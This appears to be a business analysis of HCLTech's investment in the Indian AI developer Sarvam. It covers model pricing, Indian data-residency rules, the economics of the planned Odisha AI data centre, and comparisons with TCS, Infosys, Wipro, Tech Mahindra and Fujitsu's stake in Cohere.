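Sarvam charges 38 times as much for output from Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best open-weight models, as for output from its own. Much of the difference comes from the cost of running a larger model, but customers would not pay the higher price if Sarvam 105B could do the same work. Sarvam's model is only modestly cheaper than GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An Indian client might choose it for its languages or its Indian origin, but a client that needs neither could pick any of the three.

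If Token Factory makes money, HCLTech benefits as a shareholder. It does less for the partnership, because HCLTech can download the same Chinese models and run them in its own planned data centres. HCLTech may also benefit by supplying Sarvam with computing power. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Sarvam has about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. It also mentions a $1.5 billion data centre partnership with HCLTech in the state of Odisha, but doesn't say who will pay for it.

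### What Sarvam offers clients outside India

English is the only European language that Sarvam lists for the 105B model. The model probably learned some German or Dutch from web pages, but HCLTech could hardly recommend it to E.ON or ASN for handling customers' letters. Cohere, HCLTech's partner for sovereign AI in Germany and Canada, seems a more natural choice for that work.

Indian languages are still useful to some foreign clients. Western Union, for example, could use Sarvam's speech models to help families in India who receive money from abroad. An American retailer with Indian shops or a European manufacturer with an Indian factory might want something similar. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, already sells Sarvam's speech model by the machine-hour, so these clients could try it through a supplier they know. But work in Indian languages would usually be a small part of a client's business.

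In English, Sarvam has to compete on price and the control it gives clients. Prism is perhaps its most promising product for HCLTech's Western clients, because HCLTech already does the routine work of sorting support requests for many of them. Prism answers in 44 milliseconds on one of Nvidia's newer chips and made few errors in English when its confidence was high. It costs ₹4 per million input tokens, and clients can download it, train it further on their own data and run it on their own computers.

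HCLTech can adapt Sarvam 30B and 105B in the same way. Sarvam publishes all three under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification without a fee. With the November upgrade, it also released instructions for training and running the model.

Sarvam also offers Epoch Builder, a platform for organisations that want their own models. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) reports that the platform provides base models, computing power for training, safety tests, and data on subjects such as Indian law and finance. Customers can run the finished model on their own premises. Sarvam aims the platform at banks and government departments, and it is close to what HCLTech wants to sell, so HCLTech could end up either using it or competing with it.

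The platform's base models are less impressive. They have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Sarvam trained them on 2 trillion tokens, an eighth of what it used for Sarvam 30B. A client outside India would also have little use for data on Indian law. HCLTech would probably do better to build a German insurer's private model from one already trained on German text, using the training methods it has learned from Sarvam.

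Sarvam wants to sell abroad. In November it hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) describes the appointment as a change in priorities and says Sarvam's bigger test will be turning its research into a lasting global business. HCLTech could help by introducing Sarvam to its clients, but most of them would need a model for English or another European language, where Sarvam has yet to show a clear advantage.

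## Will Indian governments and regulated firms pay?

HCLTech's best prospects with Sarvam are in India, where it hopes to sell sovereign AI to governments and regulated firms. These buyers have to keep many of their records in India, but few have to use an Indian model. They already use Sarvam's products on a large scale and seem to pay little for them. HCLTech has nevertheless committed further to this market. On 24 July 2026, a month after completing the share purchase, it signed an agreement for a data centre that would cost ten times as much as the stake.

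### What the rules require

India has no single law that requires all data to stay in the country. Each regulator sets its own rules, and some are much stricter than others.

| Area | Main requirement | Can the buyer use a foreign model? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, has required companies to store payment data only in India. They can process it abroad if they delete the foreign copy within about a day. | Yes |
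| Online lending | The RBI's 2025 rules are similar: storage in India, with brief processing abroad. | Yes |
| Other bank IT | The RBI's 2023 outsourcing rules allow foreign suppliers if the bank and the RBI can still inspect the records. | Yes |
| Insurance | Insurers must keep policy and claims records in data centres in India. | Yes, most safely one that runs in India |
| Personal data | The 2023 data protection act allows transfers abroad, except to countries the government restricts. Under rules from November 2025, the government can also order large data holders to keep certain data in India. | Yes, for now |
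| Government cloud services | Suppliers approved by the IT ministry must keep government data in India. | Yes; Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have approval |
| Defence | The armed forces keep classified systems off the internet, and purchasing rules favour Indian designs. | Only a copy on their own computers |

Except in defence, these rules are about where the data is, and a foreign model can run in India. A bank in Mumbai could comply by using a Google model in one of Google's Indian data centres, or by downloading a Chinese model to its own computers. So the rules create demand for computers in India, which helps HCLTech's data centre plans more than it helps Sarvam's models.

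Some buyers will want an Indian supplier anyway. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, so a ministry may not want to rely on Amazon even if its data never leaves Mumbai. And when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, a bank relying on the model would have lost access to it even if its data was stored safely in India.

Many public tenders also favour Indian products by letting a supplier with at least 50% local content win if it matches the lowest bid, provided its own bid was no more than 20% higher. A model trained in India would make it easier for HCLTech to reach 50%. But because HCLTech would have to match the lowest bid, the preference wouldn't let it charge more than a foreign competitor.

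Many institutions were also still cautious about using any AI. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices. An RBI committee that surveyed 612 banks and other financial institutions reported in August 2025 that only about a fifth were using or developing AI. It recommended that India develop its own models for finance. Private models might suit institutions that worry about leaks, but HCLTech would first have to persuade many of them to use AI at all.

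### What Sarvam's users pay

Sarvam's two largest reported deployments are phone campaigns to 17 million farmers for the agriculture ministry and to 45 million policyholders for an insurer. Sarvam didn't give the value of either contract or say how many people answered.

Both campaigns may have earned Sarvam little. Sarvam advertised prices from ₹1 a minute when it launched its voice agents in 2024. If each farmer and policyholder had a two-minute call at that price, the ministry would have paid ₹3.4 crore and the insurer ₹9 crore, about $1.3 million in total for calls to 62 million people. Sarvam may have charged more for designing the campaigns, or given the ministry a discount to win a well-known customer.

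The insurer had good reason to pay. If the calls persuaded only one policyholder in a thousand to renew a policy costing ₹20,000 a year, the insurer would have kept ₹90 crore in premiums, ten times the assumed cost. It could also measure the benefit by calling some customers and not others. The agriculture ministry gets better information about farmers, which may be just as useful to the country but brings in no money for the next campaign. Insurers and banks therefore look like better customers than ministries, even if ministries can reach more people.

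Sarvam's document service also earns little despite heavy use, and such low prices are a problem for HCLTech too. HCLTech would need to sell about 14 billion minutes of calls a year at ₹1 each, or ten minutes for every person in India, to add 1% to its revenue. It would do better to charge for connecting the calls to an insurer's policy records, checking the results and running the system.

One public contract is close to what HCLTech wants to sell. The Unique Identification Authority of India runs Aadhaar, the biometric identity system covering more than a billion people. PIB describes a custom Sarvam system for Aadhaar that supports ten languages, asks people for feedback when they enrol and alerts them to possible fraud. It runs on the authority's own premises, so the data stays there. A bank might want the same arrangement, and Sarvam can now show that a very demanding customer accepted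 it. But Sarvam won this work without HCLTech, and it's unclear how much the authority pays.

On its July earnings call, HCLTech described a public-sector contract to help an Indian research organisation develop a secure chip. The contract is better evidence that Indian institutions will pay HCLTech for technology they can control, although it covers chip design, not language models.

Sarvam's agreements with Indian states are mostly plans. In Tamil Nadu, Sarvam wants to work with the state and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to build a research park that includes a 20-megawatt (MW) data centre. It also plans a farming assistant for 7.9 million households and a single helpline for public services. In Odisha, an eastern mining state, it proposed a 50 MW data centre, AI cameras to check safety at industrial sites, and speech tools to help young Odia speakers prepare for jobs that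 need English.

These agreements could lead to large contracts. But even if the states help pay for the buildings, as they are offering to do, they may not buy much of what the buildings produce.

### What the IndiaAI Mission gave Sarvam

The national government has also supported Sarvam more as a developer than as a supplier. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, Sarvam got the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months at a 40% discount.

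Six months of 4,096 chips comes to about 18 million chip-hours. If the ₹246.72 crore that the government lists is the full price, each chip-hour cost roughly ₹138. The subsidy made the training possible, but Sarvam would still have paid about 60% of that price, which is ₹83 an hour or ₹148 crore in total. That is more than three times its FY26 revenue and over a quarter of all the money it had raised by March 2026.

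The programme could make it harder for HCLTech to rent out chips. It offers start-ups, researchers and public bodies more than 38,000 chips at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 an hour. Some are older or weaker models than HCLTech would buy, and a private bank can't simply use the programme's chips for its daily work. But a start-up or a ministry may see little reason to rent from HCLTech at several times the price.

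### From the stake to a data centre in Odisha

Sarvam had agreed to build in Odisha well before HCLTech became a shareholder. On 6 February 2026, it signed a memorandum of understanding with the state for a $2.3 billion centre with around 25,000 AI chips, according to India TV's *Odisha to establish Sovereign AI Park* (2026). In Lokmat Times' *Reimagining growth*, Mukesh Mahaling, the state's IT minister, put the cost at around ₹20,000 crore and promised significant incentives for the investment.

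Sarvam couldn't have paid for this itself. By March it had raised $54 million, less than a fortieth of the cost, and even the $308 million it raised later in the year was far too little. It needed a partner that could borrow, and HCLTech had a strong balance sheet and wanted more business in India.

On 13 July, less than three weeks after completing the share purchase, HCLTech announced that it would invest up to ₹3,500 crore in AI data centres. In its results statement, it put this at about $370 million and said the business could grow to 50 MW. On 24 July, HCLTech (2026) announced that its first centre would be in Odisha's planned Sovereign AI Park, in partnership with Sarvam and the state government. The cost was now ₹14,257 crore (about $1.48 billion, as converted by Reuters), including an unspecified amount of state aid. Vijayakumar said the project would "unlock the scale of our strategic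 partnership with Sarvam".

HCLTech signed two memoranda that day. PTI's *HCL, Sarvam AI To Set Up Data Centre, Global Delivery Centre* (2026) reports that the one for the data centre included Sarvam, while HCLTech alone agreed to open a delivery centre, an office from which its engineers serve clients around the world. The Odisha Chief Minister's Office, in *Odisha Enters a New Era of AI and Digital Innovation* (2026), puts the delivery centre's cost at ₹730 crore and expects the two projects to create more than 5,000 skilled jobs. Most of these jobs will presumably be in the delivery centre, because data centres employ few people once they are running. HCLTech could therefore offer the state jobs that Sarvam could not, which may have helped it get the aid.

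The state also had political reasons to support the project. The chief minister, Mohan Charan Majhi, told reporters that Indian AI was now "at par with any global technology". Sarvam's test results don't support this claim, but a government that believes it, or wants voters to believe it, may buy an Indian model even if better ones are available.

### How the two sums fit together

The July figures of ₹3,500 crore for 50 MW come to about $7 million per MW. Abhishek Bhandari, an analyst at Nomura, pointed out on the call that this would pay for an ordinary data centre but not one full of AI chips. Tata Consultancy Services had given a similar figure for its own planned centres, about $1 billion for every 150 MW, because its clients would bring their own computers (Mint's *TCS announces monster AI pivot amid muted Q2 outing* (2025)).

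Vijayakumar replied that the ₹3,500 crore would pay for only a fraction of the 50 MW, including the computers. Sudheer Guntupalli, of Kotak Mahindra Asset Management, then suggested that a complete 50 MW centre would cost nearly ₹30,000 crore. Vijayakumar agreed with the rough calculation and said HCLTech didn't intend to invest anywhere near that much.

Guntupalli estimates a cost of about ₹600 crore per MW, and Sarvam's February plan came to ₹400 crore per MW. At those costs, ₹3,500 crore would pay for 6–9 MW and ₹14,257 crore for 24–36 MW. HCLTech hasn't confirmed any capacity figure. As BTW Media notes in *HCLTech plans AI data centre in Odisha*, the 50 MW in Sarvam's plan was for the whole park, and HCLTech has not disclosed its share.

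Most likely, ₹3,500 crore is HCLTech's own contribution and ₹14,257 crore is the full cost, to which lenders, suppliers and the state would also contribute. HCLTech would then supply about a quarter of the money, a common proportion for a project that relies heavily on debt. HCLTech's July statements are compatible with this but don't confirm it. On 13 July, Vijayakumar said he would start small and decide on further investment once he saw how the business performed. A memorandum eleven days later giving the most the partners might spend over five years would fit that plan, while a full commitment to ₹14,257 crore would have been a sharp change.

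### Who borrows, who supplies the chips and who rents them

If HCLTech contributes ₹3,500 crore, the other ₹10,757 crore, or about $1.1 billion, has to come from other sources. HCLTech plans to invest through a new subsidiary with subsidiaries of its own, according to w.media's *HCLTech to invest up to US$ 363 million* (2026). These companies would probably do the borrowing. HCLTech has not named a lender.

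It hasn't named a chip supplier either. Nvidia is the obvious candidate, since Sarvam trains its models on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia became a shareholder in August. Vijayakumar mentioned possible arrangements with chip and computer makers, and said HCLTech could finance hardware "against contracted demand". In such a deal, a client signs a contract to rent the chips for several years. A lender or manufacturer then pays for the chips and relies on the rent for repayment. This reduces HCLTech's risk, provided the client can pay.

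HCLTech's first customers are also unknown. Early in the July call, Vijayakumar said the company was in advanced discussions with clients so that some capacity would be in use from the first day. Later he referred to commitments HCLTech already had, though he may have meant agreements in principle. HCLTech will also use part of the capacity itself, in services it sells to foreign clients at a fixed price.

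Sarvam probably wants to be a customer too, since it is looking for thousands more chips. But HCLTech would then depend on Sarvam as both a shareholder and a landlord. If Sarvam ran out of money, HCLTech's stake in it would lose most of its value, and HCLTech's data centre would lose a major tenant at the same time.

The project has shown little sign of progress since July. BTW Media suggested that a contractor, an equipment order or the start of work would be better evidence than the memorandum. HCLTech's headlines in October and November mentioned none of these. The company also hasn't said when the site will open or where its power will come from. Four months isn't long for a project of this size, but the chips can't generate revenue until the building is ready.

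### How such a centre makes or loses money

An AI data centre has high fixed costs because the owner buys the chips at the start, and they lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Its profit therefore depends mainly on the hourly price and on utilisation, the share of available hours that customers pay for.

A centre with 4,000 chips, for example, would need about 8 MW and cost ₹3,200 crore at the cost per chip in Sarvam's February plan. That is close to what HCLTech could build with its own ₹3,500 crore. The other assumptions in this example are invented but plausible.

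| Yearly cost | Assumption | ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|
| Wear and ageing of computers | ₹2,400 crore over five years | 480 |
| Wear of building and power equipment | ₹800 crore over 20 years | 40 |
| Financing | 9% on the average value still invested | 170 |
| Electricity | 8 MW at ₹7 per kilowatt-hour | 50 |
| Staff, repairs and other costs | | 60 |
| **Total** | | **800** |

If customers rented every chip for every hour of the year, the centre would have to charge ₹228 an hour to cover these costs. Since no centre is ever completely full, it has to charge more.

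| Utilisation | Profit at ₹200 an hour | Profit at ₹300 an hour | Profit at ₹400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −₹450 crore | −₹274 crore | −₹99 crore |
| 70% | −₹309 crore | −₹64 crore | ₹181 crore |
| 90% | −₹169 crore | ₹146 crore | ₹461 crore |

At ₹300 an hour (about $3), the centre breaks even at 76% utilisation. That's hard to reach with Indian office work alone. A bank's customers mostly call during the day, so the chips that answer the calls may be idle half the time. HCLTech could use them at night to train models or serve American clients, whose day begins as India's ends.

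Sarvam could use all 4,000 chips itself to train a large model, but at ₹300 per chip per hour it would owe about ₹1,050 crore a year. That is 23 times its FY26 revenue and more than a third of the money it raised in 2026. It could pay that only while investors kept funding it.

Vijayakumar told analysts that HCLTech would earn most of its money from the services it sells around the computing. "For us, megawatt isn't the product", he said. In the example, the centre loses ₹64 crore at 70% utilisation and ₹300 an hour. If it helped HCLTech sell another ₹400 crore of services at a 16.9% margin, the company-wide figure in June, the extra profit would just cover that loss. But HCLTech shouldn't count services that it could have sold using rented computers.

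The other part of his plan is harder to justify economically. He said that 50 MW was enough for a large business in small language models, though not in frontier models. That is surely right, but 50 MW may be far more than such a business needs. Suppose one chip can process 5,000 tokens a second with a small model. At 2,300 tokens a call, 4,000 chips at 70% utilisation could summarise about 16 billion phone calls a month, or 11 for every person in India. Even if speech recognition and an artificial voice needed another ten times as much computing, the centre could still handle about one call per person every month.

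Small models attract clients because they need so little computing power, but that also makes it difficult to use a data centre's full capacity. HCLTech would probably need to use much of that capacity for training, or for the larger open-weight models that some clients prefer to Sarvam's.

### Should a services company own data centres?

On the same call, Gaurav Rateria of Morgan Stanley raised a more basic objection. When companies moved their systems to the cloud, IT services firms earned money from the move while Amazon, Microsoft and Google paid for the data centres. He asked why HCLTech had to build its own this time.

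Vijayakumar answered with his usual argument for private AI systems. Clients could set up private networks with a cloud company, but he thought HCLTech's small models would be cheaper and better for sensitive data. This explains why a client might want a private model, but not why HCLTech should own a data centre. A bank that insists on keeping its data on its own premises wouldn't use a data centre in Odisha, and one that accepts an outside host can also choose Amazon or Google. HCLTech's centre would mainly suit clients that accept an outside host but want an Indian one, such as state governments and some banks.

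Guntupalli worried that chips might no longer be scarce by the time HCLTech's centre was running. Companies around the world had announced almost 100 gigawatts of AI data centres, and some, including Meta and SpaceX, had begun to rent out computing power. Vijayakumar replied that the market was still "heavily GPU starved", meaning short of AI chips, and that the companies renting out computing power did so because it was so profitable. He also thought that 50 MW was too small a share of world demand to go unused.

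KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) puts India's data centre capacity at 1,900 MW in FY26, about twice the level two years earlier, and HCLTech expects 5,000–7,000 MW by 2030. On that forecast, 50 MW would be only 1.0–1.6% of the capacity added by then. But these figures measure supply. If demand falls short, owners will compete for the same tenants, and a small centre without the biggest buyers' chip discounts could be among the first to struggle.

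The change would also be large for HCLTech. In the example, even a centre at 90% utilisation and ₹300 an hour would return only about 10% a year on the original investment before tax and financing, compared with the 40.7% HCLTech earns on its existing capital. HCLTech also has little cash left each year after paying dividends. In the year to June, it kept about $120 million of its free cash flow, roughly a third of what it plans to invest in data centres.

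Vijayakumar promised not to change the dividend policy and to spread the spending over several years. After the first ₹3,500 crore, he wants the business to fund its growth from its own cash flow and partners' money. HCLTech also has large cash reserves to draw on and hardly any debt.

That is also why borrowing $1.1 billion would be such a departure. If HCLTech controls the new subsidiaries, their debts will appear in its group accounts, whichever company signs the loan. Whether HCLTech guarantees repayment matters more. Without a guarantee, a complete failure would cost it up to ₹3,500 crore, about 75% of one quarter's profit. If HCLTech guaranteed all the borrowing and the chips became worthless, it could lose as much as nine months' profit, less whatever Odisha had contributed.

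## Are Indian IT services firms moving into model development?

HCLTech's stake in Sarvam and its planned data centre bring it closer to AI models but do not make it a model developer. Among its main Indian rivals, Tech Mahindra has trained a language model from scratch and Infosys has built several small ones, while TCS and Wipro have mostly worked with other companies' models. The largest sums are going into data centres.

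### Five different activities

People often use "building AI" for five activities that need very different amounts of money and different skills. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Activity | Rough cost | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training a foundation model from scratch | A few million dollars for a very small model, tens of millions for models like Sarvam's, hundreds of millions or more at the frontier | AI research, preparing trillions of tokens of text, keeping thousands of chips working together |
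| Training an existing model further | $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly salaries | Preparing data, testing, knowledge of the client's work |
| Owning shares in a model developer | The price of the stake: $150 million for HCLTech | Judging young companies, negotiating rights |
| Hosting models | About $7 million per megawatt without AI chips, $60 million or more with them | Construction, power, cooling, finance |
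| Installing other companies' models | Little beyond salaries and staff training | Software engineering, security, knowledge of the client's systems |

The cost of computing doesn't explain why so few IT services companies train models from scratch. HCLTech paid Sarvam nearly six times the full price of the computing that Sarvam got through the IndiaAI Mission. The main training run also used a surprisingly small part of that computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter the model uses. For Sarvam 105B, that comes to about half a million hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, or $1 million at $2 an hour. Sarvam had access to about 18 million chip-hours. It trained other models too, but a lot of the time probably went on experiments, generating artificial text and reinforcement learning. HCLTech could easily buy the chip-hours, but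 it would have more trouble finding people who know which experiments to run.

Training an existing model further takes far less computing. Suppose HCLTech trained Sarvam 30B on a billion tokens (roughly 750 million English words) of a bank's documents. By the same rule, this would take one chip about ten hours and cost $20. In practice, the engineers would need several chips to fit the model in memory and would repeat the training many times, but the computing would still cost only thousands of dollars. Ten engineers who spent six months preparing the data and testing the results would cost $500,000 at a salary of $100,000 a year.

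Nearly all the cost is therefore labour, which is what HCLTech sells. But many clients won't need further training, because an ordinary model can look up their documents when it answers a question. For those clients, HCLTech would be installing a model, which its competitors can do just as well.

### Where HCLTech stands

Most of HCLTech's AI work is still installing and running models that other companies have trained. Vijayakumar said in The Core's *why ai scare trading could continue this week too* that AI Force, the company's main AI platform, used existing language models. By the end of June 2026, HCLTech had put the platform into 92 client accounts and completed more than 1,000 projects through its AI Labs, which help clients try out the technology.

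HCLTech was interested in small models well before it invested in Sarvam. In *AI adoption delivering strong ROI* (Dhruvaraj, 2025), its chief technology officer, Vijay Guntur, said the company was exploring them for industries such as telecoms and manufacturing. HCLTech's *Engineering the Future with AI* also lists small language models among the company's applied research subjects.

HCLTech says it is building a small model for IT operations. Such a model might read an employee's complaint that the office network keeps disconnecting, look for the cause in the system's logs and suggest a fix. HCLTech handles fault reports for hundreds of large organisations, so it has plenty of suitable data. But many of those reports belong to clients, and a bank may not want its reports used to train a model that also serves other banks.

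On the July earnings call, Vijayakumar did not say what base model HCLTech was using, what data it was training on or whether any client had tried the result. The base is probably an existing open-weight model, because training a new one from scratch would cost much more and hardly improve its answers about network faults.

HCLTech's stock exchange filing on Sarvam is less clear about what kind of training the company has in mind. In a passage quoted by Upstox, HCLTech wrote that the investment would enable it to "develop industry and client-specific language models", which could mean training them from scratch or adapting existing models. Vijayakumar's remarks in July suggest adapting existing models. He talked about training small language models (SLMs) on clients' own data, and HCLTech was preparing employees for a new job, "SLM builder". Sarvam will do the expensive training from scratch,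 partly with HCLTech's money.

Vijayakumar also said on that call that the biggest opportunity was "not to rent AI but to own the full stack", by which he meant data centres, computing power and models for particular clients. HCLTech may end up owning less of this than he implied. The base model will usually come from another developer, and a bank that pays HCLTech to train a model on its loan files will presumably want to own the result. HCLTech would keep its methods, its software and its staff's experience.

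HCLTech's chief executive has supported Indian models since at least February 2025, when Business Standard reported his view that India should build its own large language models to depend less on other countries. He warned that "we should not assume" models would stay open source. His remarks are evidence that he was worried about foreign control of AI 16 months before the American order against Anthropic's models. But he was recommending a policy for India, and an IT services company could support that policy without buying shares in a developer.

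### TCS and its data centres

TCS, the largest Indian IT services company, is spending far more than HCLTech on data centres for running models. In November 2025, TCS and TPG, an American investment firm, agreed to invest up to ₹18,000 crore in HyperVault, TCS's data centre business. TPG will supply up to ₹8,820 crore and expects to own between 27.5% and 49% of HyperVault. If both companies invest the full amount, TCS will contribute ₹9,180 crore, more than six times what HCLTech paid for its Sarvam shares.

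In September 2026, less than three months after HCLTech and Sarvam announced their deal, TCS said HyperVault had secured land for a campus in Hyderabad. The campus could reach 1 gigawatt, 20 times the capacity HCLTech hopes to build eventually. TCS expects HyperVault and its partners to invest up to ₹70,000 crore. They will build in stages as customers need the space.

That budget comes to ₹70 crore per megawatt, less than an eighth of the ₹600 crore Guntupalli estimated for a complete AI data centre. TCS must therefore expect customers to pay for most of the chips, as it did when it first announced its data centre plans. It will rent them space, and they will bear most of the loss if new chips make the old ones obsolete. HCLTech wants to supply the computers as well, which could earn it more from each megawatt but would expose it to much more of this risk.

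TCS is building the Hyderabad campus for frontier developers and for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. OpenAI had already become HyperVault's first customer in February 2026, agreeing to take 100 megawatts with an option to expand to 1 gigawatt. TCS thus expects to make money from foreign models whether or not India develops good ones.

In 2025 TCS also launched SovereignSecure, a sovereign cloud service that keeps the data of Indian public bodies and regulated firms in India. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with ManageEngine, part of the Indian software company Zoho, to encourage more Indian organisations to use sovereign clouds. These services compete with HCLTech's plans for India, even though TCS doesn't own a stake in a model developer.

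TCS's management has shown little interest in training large models. When TCS announced the Hyderabad campus, its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, said HyperVault would combine infrastructure with the company's cloud, engineering, business transformation and AI skills, but he did not mention a TCS model. According to Outlook Business, HCLTech concentrated on sovereign AI and data centres in its July earnings call, while TCS spent much of its own on hiring, pay and training. TCS said more than 114,000 of its 593,798 employees, nearly a fifth, had advanced AI skills. Most of them are presumably learning to use models and install them for clients.

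### Infosys, Wipro and Tech Mahindra

In January 2025, Infosys and Tech Mahindra were building their own small models to save clients money, while TCS, Wipro and HCLTech preferred to build on existing foundation models, according to *Indian IT firms take a divergent AI view* (Bardia, 2025). HCLTech has since moved somewhat closer to the approach taken by Infosys and Tech Mahindra.

Infosys launched small models for banking and IT operations in October 2024 and had four by the following January. It reportedly developed the first two with Sarvam's help. If so, Infosys got some of Sarvam's expertise as an ordinary partner 20 months before HCLTech invested. Infosys also had a model for IT operations long before HCLTech could offer one.

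Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, has sounded keener on Indian models than its chairman, Nandan Nilekani. In early 2025 Parekh said that models were becoming cheaper to build and that India should invest in foundation models, according to Inc42's *India Needs To Build Own LLMs To Reduce Reliance On Other Countries*. He also said "we" should build small language models "when the time is right". He probably meant India, since Infosys already had some.

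Infosys, another Indian IT services company, funded an AI developer before HCLTech did. It was among the donors that supported OpenAI when it began in December 2015. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, so Infosys got no shares.

Wipro has a broader AI programme and less interest in training its own models. In July 2023 it promised to spend $1 billion on AI over three years, more than six times HCLTech's investment in Sarvam. It planned to spread the money across its platforms, research, staff training and support for start-ups, which it could do without training a foundation model.

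Tech Mahindra has gone further into training models than the other four. In 2024 it released Indus, a model for Hindi and dozens of its dialects. Indus has about 1.2 billion parameters, roughly 1/90 as many as Sarvam 105B. Tech Mahindra reportedly built it for less than $5 million.

Much of the work was collecting language data. Intel's *Tech Mahindra Bridges India's Language Gap with AI* describes how Tech Mahindra sent teams to villages in the Hindi-speaking north to gather samples of dialects, which few translators knew. Nikhil Malhotra, who led the project, said the teams had to win over village elders who were "concerned about giving away their language". Tech Mahindra also set up a website where people could submit recordings without giving personal details, and its charitable foundation helped collect more.

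An IT services company can evidently train a small model for languages that the large developers neglect, but it is less clear how it would earn much from one. Farmers who speak a Hindi dialect are unlikely to pay for a model, and the ministries that serve them pay little per call. Sarvam and the large foreign developers have also improved their models' Hindi since 2024, so a 1.2-billion-parameter model has a narrower advantage in dialects.

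Tech Mahindra is continuing to build models anyway. It is the only one of these five companies among the 12 organisations the government chose to develop models under the IndiaAI Mission. With subsidised chips, it can train larger models at a lower cost than its rivals.

| Company | Work on models | Amount or scale |
|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | Installs others' models, has begun to train small ones further, owns about 10% of Sarvam | ₹1,427 crore for the stake; up to ₹3,500 crore for data centres |
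| TCS | Mainly builds on others' models | Up to ₹18,000 crore with TPG for HyperVault; up to ₹70,000 crore with partners in Hyderabad |
| Infosys | Builds its own small models | Four small models by January 2025 |
| Wipro | Mainly builds on others' models | $1 billion for all AI work over three years from 2023 |
| Tech Mahindra | Trained Indus from scratch, develops models under the IndiaAI Mission | Reportedly under $5 million for Indus |

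### Will other companies copy HCLTech?

There are good reasons to think Indian IT services firms will move into model development. A stake like HCLTech's costs a large firm only a few weeks' profit and gives it an answer to investors who complain that it has no technology of its own. The American order in June also gave every Indian company a reason to want a domestic supplier. India has few serious model developers, so a firm that waits may find that a competitor already owns part of the best ones. HCLTech hasn't disclosed any right that would stop TCS or Infosys from buying Sarvam shares in a later round.

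HCLTech's recent results could also tempt its rivals to follow it. EconoTimes reported that HCLTech's revenue grew by 2.3% in the September quarter from the previous quarter in constant currency, compared with 1.2% at Infosys, 0.5% at TCS and no growth at Wipro. Sarvam can hardly have contributed to this, but a board looking for a new strategy may copy the fastest-growing company without working out why it grew.

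If several IT companies bought stakes in Indian AI developers, the effect could be considerable. Three more investments of $150 million each would total $450 million, more than eight times what Sarvam had raised by March 2026. The developers would have money from companies that could also introduce them to large clients. Some of the IT companies might then learn enough to train models themselves, particularly if training kept getting cheaper, as Parekh expected.

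The business model of IT services companies gives them a strong reason to leave model training to others. A foundation model costs millions of dollars before it has any customers. It needs only a small team of specialists, and it can lose most of its value if another developer releases a better one for free. Installing and adapting models employs thousands of people, and that work continues whichever developer is ahead. Investing in a data centre is riskier than doing this service work, but the owner can rent the data centre to any developer.

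Open-weight models make it even easier for services firms to avoid training their own. On the July call, Ravi Menon of Axis Capital asked whether HCLTech was building data centres because more clients wanted to run open-weight models on hardware they controlled. Vijayakumar said "absolutely", and added that closed models had significant limitations. That demand helps HCLTech as a host, but clients can use open-weight models from Google or China as well as India. A services company that trained its own large model would also compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which now bring it work as partners.

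Planned spending so far suggests that Indian IT companies are moving into infrastructure and partnerships. TCS and its partners might spend up to 49 times as much in Hyderabad as HCLTech paid for its Sarvam shares, and even HCLTech plans to spend more on data centres than it spent on the stake. Both companies have given upper limits and plan to build in stages, so some of this money may never be spent. But the Hyderabad spending would have to fall by about 98% to match the Sarvam investment.

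Infosys and Tech Mahindra both released their first models in 2024, two years before HCLTech bought into Sarvam, so they weren't responding to HCLTech. HCLTech is also an odd example of an IT company becoming a model developer, because it paid another company to do the training. HCLTech will not have set a pattern until a second large Indian IT company buys a similar stake or releases a foundation model that clients choose over the free alternatives.

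Indian IT services firms seem more likely to take up further training of small models than to buy shares in developers or train models from scratch. Further training needs little capital and a lot of labour, and it is close to the work these companies already sell. If clients want it, TCS and Wipro can start without owning part of a developer. HCLTech would then have to compete on the quality of its work, and its access to Sarvam's engineers might give it some advantage.

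### What Fujitsu got from a similar stake

Fujitsu, a Japanese company that earns most of its money from IT services, made a similar investment in July 2024, two years before HCLTech. It bought a stake of undisclosed size in Cohere, a Canadian developer that now also partners with HCLTech. Fujitsu wanted a Japanese-language model that banks, government bodies and other cautious clients could run privately, and HCLTech wants to sell something very similar in India.

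Fujitsu and Cohere had a product within three months. They started with Cohere's Command R+ model, trained it further for Japanese business use and named the result Takane. Fujitsu began selling it in September 2024. Fujitsu had also announced that it would be the exclusive provider of the services the two companies developed together.

Fujitsu got this without training a foundation model from scratch. It needed a good base model, Japanese data and a developer willing to help, and it could use its own sales staff to find clients. HCLTech has all of these for Indian languages, but after five months it had not announced a joint product with Sarvam or an exclusive right to sell one. Fujitsu and Cohere had probably started work before they announced their partnership, so HCLTech may not be as far behind as the dates suggest.

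The investment didn't transform Fujitsu's business. When Fujitsu invested, Cohere's revenue was about $35 million a year and Fujitsu's was more than $20 billion. Sales of Takane would have to be many times Cohere's total revenue at the time to add even 1% to Fujitsu's. Fujitsu's stake in Cohere has probably been a reasonable investment, because Cohere's valuation had risen by about a quarter, to about $7 billion, by September 2025, though the stake will have shrunk as a percentage of the company as Cohere issued new shares.

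Fujitsu's stake also didn't stop Cohere from signing up other IT services companies, including HCLTech, and Cohere didn't require them to buy shares. Fujitsu's clearest advantage over these partners is Takane, which it got by agreeing with Cohere to build a particular product for a particular market. HCLTech could make a similar agreement with Sarvam, for example for a private banking model in Indian languages, and its shareholding might help it get good terms.
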